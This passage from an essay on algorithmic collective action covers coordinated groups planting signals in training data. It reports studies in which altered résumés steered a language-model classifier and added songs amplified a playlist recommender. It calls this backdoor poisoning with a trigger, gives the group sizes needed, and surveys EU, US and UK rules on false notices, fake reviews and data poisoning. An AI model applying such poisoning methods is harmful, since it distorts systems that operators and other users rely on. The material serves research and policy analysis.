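The number ξ is an upper limit on how much of the ordinary data already contains the signal. Δ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how strongly that data can favour another label over the desired one. The last term allows for an imperfect classifier, and ε is zero if the classifier is the best possible for its training data.

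A small group is guaranteed to succeed if its signal is rare enough in everyone else's data. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary résumés has the unusual formatting, Δ is 1, its worst value, and ε is zero. A group with 0.1% of the data is then guaranteed a success rate of at least 90%, and a group with 1% at least 99%. With 0.01%, the guaranteed rate is almost zero.

This works because the group competes only with ordinary examples that contain the same signal. Among a million résumés, a group of 1,000 would compete with only about 100 such examples.

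Freelancers can usually edit their résumés but not the platform's labels. In that case, only members who already have the desired label can help plant the signal. If at least 10% of people with any given kind of résumé have that label, the group in the example needs about 0.9% of the data to be sure of 90% success, nine times as much as before.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each résumé with IT skills. The group needed fewer than 100 altered résumés for almost perfect success when it could also change the labels, and a few hundred when it could not. Models trained for longer were easier to influence because they had learned the patterns in the data more thoroughly.

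Technically, planting a signal is the same as backdoor poisoning, with the formatting as the trigger. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the connection but call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because they see members as legitimately pursuing interests that differ from the company's. That argument is moral, and the theorem applies equally to a group of fraudsters.

### Fans who add a song to their playlists

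Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied a more sympathetic case, asking whether fans could promote a little-known artist by adding one new song to playlists they already own. Fans could make no other changes, so that the playlists would remain pleasant to listen to.

They used a public version of a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users, and trained it on one million Spotify playlists. The experiment ran offline and did not affect either service. They measured amplification, which is the share of test playlists for which the system recommended the song, divided by the share of training playlists that fans had changed. The last column of the table follows from the other figures.

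| Playlists changed | Amplification with random placement | Amplification with chosen placement | Test playlists that received the song, with chosen placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

In this table, the fans put their song next to the least common song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain that rare song, so the fans' playlists compete with little other data, just as with a rare signal in a résumé. At best, amplification reached about 25, and the fans' song got 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner say that as few as 60 playlists could achieve this, but their detailed results show this level of amplification at 0.025% of the data, or roughly 250 playlists.

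The figures in the table are for fans who know how common every song is. When a group with 1% of playlists used public streaming counts instead, it kept more than 85% of the effect, and a group with 0.1% kept about half. The researchers also chose the group's playlists at random, but real fans share tastes, so their playlists would probably influence a narrower range of recommendations.

The song's gains came at the expense of other songs. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that the losses were spread across songs of all popularity levels, and that in less than 15% of cases the new song displaced a relevant one. But they counted a song as relevant only if it was in a hidden part of the listener's playlist. That measure would hardly capture the loss to an unknown artist who missed a chance to be discovered.

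### When several groups act, or users can't affect training

Several groups may act on a real platform at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to several groups that plant signals in the same classifier, and examines how their success depends on their sizes and how closely their goals align. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) adds limits that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others, and checks them on synthetic and US Census data.

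*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) considers users who cannot influence training but work together to find changes to their inputs that correct a trained model's harmful decisions. By the usual definitions this is evasion, not poisoning, although the users' motives may be the same.

Defences against poisoning can also weaken a protest. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action against models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. Such training makes it harder for a group to succeed, whatever its aims. Caps on each account's contribution have the same effect.

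### Harm to others and the problem of motive

Supporters of collective action usually say it differs from an attack because it is authentic. Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), contrasts the playlist strategy with adversarial techniques that are "often artificially designed and sometimes malicious in intent". The distinction is useful because real listeners who add a song they like to a playlist are not pretending to be anyone else.

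But an authentic campaign can still do harm, as the Vietnamese network shows. Even a friendly campaign can disadvantage people without organised supporters. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists could use the method to increase their lead, and that anyone who controls many playlists could use it for private gain.

A platform can't verify motives from its training data. If a record company paid 250 playlist owners to add a song in exactly the places where fans would have put it, the recommender would receive identical data. A public appeal or a record of payments may reveal the difference.

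It therefore seems better for operators to judge campaigns by what they can observe, such as whether the participants are separate people, whether they changed only their own data, and how much the campaign harms others. A group that asks for more exposure for its own work deserves more tolerance than one that tries to remove somebody else's. Some cases remain hard, such as a boycott, which is meant to harm its target but may be entirely justified.

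### What the law prohibits

The main laws in this area depend more on false identity, false content and a record of bad reports than on coordination. They also cover different systems, and one is not yet in force:

| Rule | What it covers | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 22 | Priority for reports from accredited organisations | Online platforms, except some smaller ones | In force |
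| EU Digital Services Act, Article 23 | Frequent, clearly unfounded notices and complaints | Online platforms, except some smaller ones | In force |
| US rule on reviews and testimonials | Fake reviews, paid sentiment, some review suppression, fake followers | Mainly businesses | In force since October 2024 |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Fake reviews and undisclosed incentives | Businesses, including those that publish reviews | Review rules in force since April 2025 |
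| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Protection against data poisoning | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Unfounded notices under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Under Article 23, reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*, platforms must warn people who "frequently submit notices or complaints that are manifestly unfounded" and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. Platforms must decide case by case, considering factors that include the number and share of unfounded notices, the seriousness of the misuse and, where they can identify it, the person's intention.

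This rule works better against one person who files many false notices than against many people who file one each. If 300 accounts each submit a single false notice about a musician, none of them has submitted false notices frequently. The article also does not cover blocks, mutes or star ratings, because it applies only to notices of illegal content and complaints about a platform's decisions.

### Trusted flaggers

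Article 22 lets national regulators accredit organisations as trusted flaggers if they have expertise in a kind of illegal content, are independent of platforms, and report accurately and objectively. Platforms must give trusted flaggers' notices priority, but the platforms still decide what to do about the content. Regulators can suspend or withdraw the status if an organisation's notices are inaccurate or poorly supported.

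Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed eight people from seven of these organisations and held a workshop with some of them. Forty-six organisations were accredited when recruitment began, and ten more by the time of writing. One organisation said its application took six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work. Several had no separate budget for flagging, and staff did it on top of their other duties.

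The platforms' reporting systems added to the flaggers' work. Meta accepted only 20 web addresses at a time, and another platform accepted ten, through a link that expired after an hour. Flaggers also struggled to find their own reports in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. One flagger's organisation had filed tens of reports, but the flagger thought the database contained perhaps fewer than ten of them.

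One organisation also helped people recover credible accounts they had lost after others misused the reporting system, so trusted flaggers can correct false reports as well as file true ones. But these interviews suggest trusted flaggers could check only a small fraction of the disputes on a large platform.

Seven organisations are a small sample, and Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview platforms or regulators or measure how often flaggers were right. They also say it is unclear whether reporting patterns feed back into platforms' algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether a trusted flagger's report becomes a training label. Legal scholars they cite worry that public authorities could use trusted-flagger status for censorship by proxy, which would give official priority to the sort of reports that the Vietnamese network filed.

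### Fake reviews in the United States

The US rule on fake reviews (Federal Register, 2024) prohibits a business from writing, creating or selling a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, has used the product or had the experience described. A business also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, including attacks on a rival, but it may send all its customers a general request for reviews. Organising people is therefore lawful in itself, and the rule does not apply to private individuals who join a one-star protest.

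The rule also affects how shops defend themselves. A business may not imply that it displays most or all of its reviews if it hides some because they are negative. It may withhold reviews it reasonably believes are fake, as long as it applies the same criteria to positive ones. A shop that investigates sudden bursts of one-star reviews but not of five-star reviews could have trouble meeting this condition.

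The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was slow to begin enforcing the rule. It sent ten warning letters in December 2025, and DLA Piper (2025) reported that the FTC had so far alleged a violation in only one case, against Growth Cave. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes two more cases from the following spring. The makers of the supplement TruHeight allegedly offered incentives for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. Premium Home Service allegedly posted five-star reviews of repair businesses that did not exist. Civil penalties can exceed $53,000 per violation.

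In November 2026 the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations about reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton, according to *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Shein did not admit liability, but the order prohibits it from suppressing negative reviews. In all four cases, the FTC accused a company of making itself look better, and none involved a campaign to lower somebody else's rating.

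### Fake reviews in the United Kingdom

UK law treats a review as fake if it purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but does not. Submitting or commissioning one is automatically an unfair commercial practice, according to RPC's *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices* (2026). Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones off their sites. Taylor Wessing (2026) says these steps include systems to detect suspicious reviews, investigate them and remove them where appropriate.

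The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces these rules, can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover. In July 2025 it checked the websites of more than 100 businesses and found that over half might be breaking the rules, according to BCLP. In March 2026 it opened five investigations into reviews, and said at the time that it had reached no conclusions.

Cochrane (2026) reported in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA had settled seven consumer cases since April and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million. Those totals cover cases ranging from parking to air travel, so they are not evidence of how strictly the CMA enforces the rules on reviews.

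### Data poisoning under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act is the only one of these rules that addresses data poisoning by name. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks meant to manipulate their training data. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

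Standalone high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Ordinary spam filters, shopping recommenders and Community Notes are not on the list, so most systems that learn from public feedback will fall outside this requirement even after it takes effect.

The Act would cover a classifier that employers use to filter job applications, so it is relevant to the résumé experiment. If freelancers agreed to plant a signal in their own résumés, the provider might regard this as an attack on its training data. The freelancers could reply that the article is about unauthorised third parties, whereas they are users editing documents that the platform asked them to supply. The Act does not settle who would be right.
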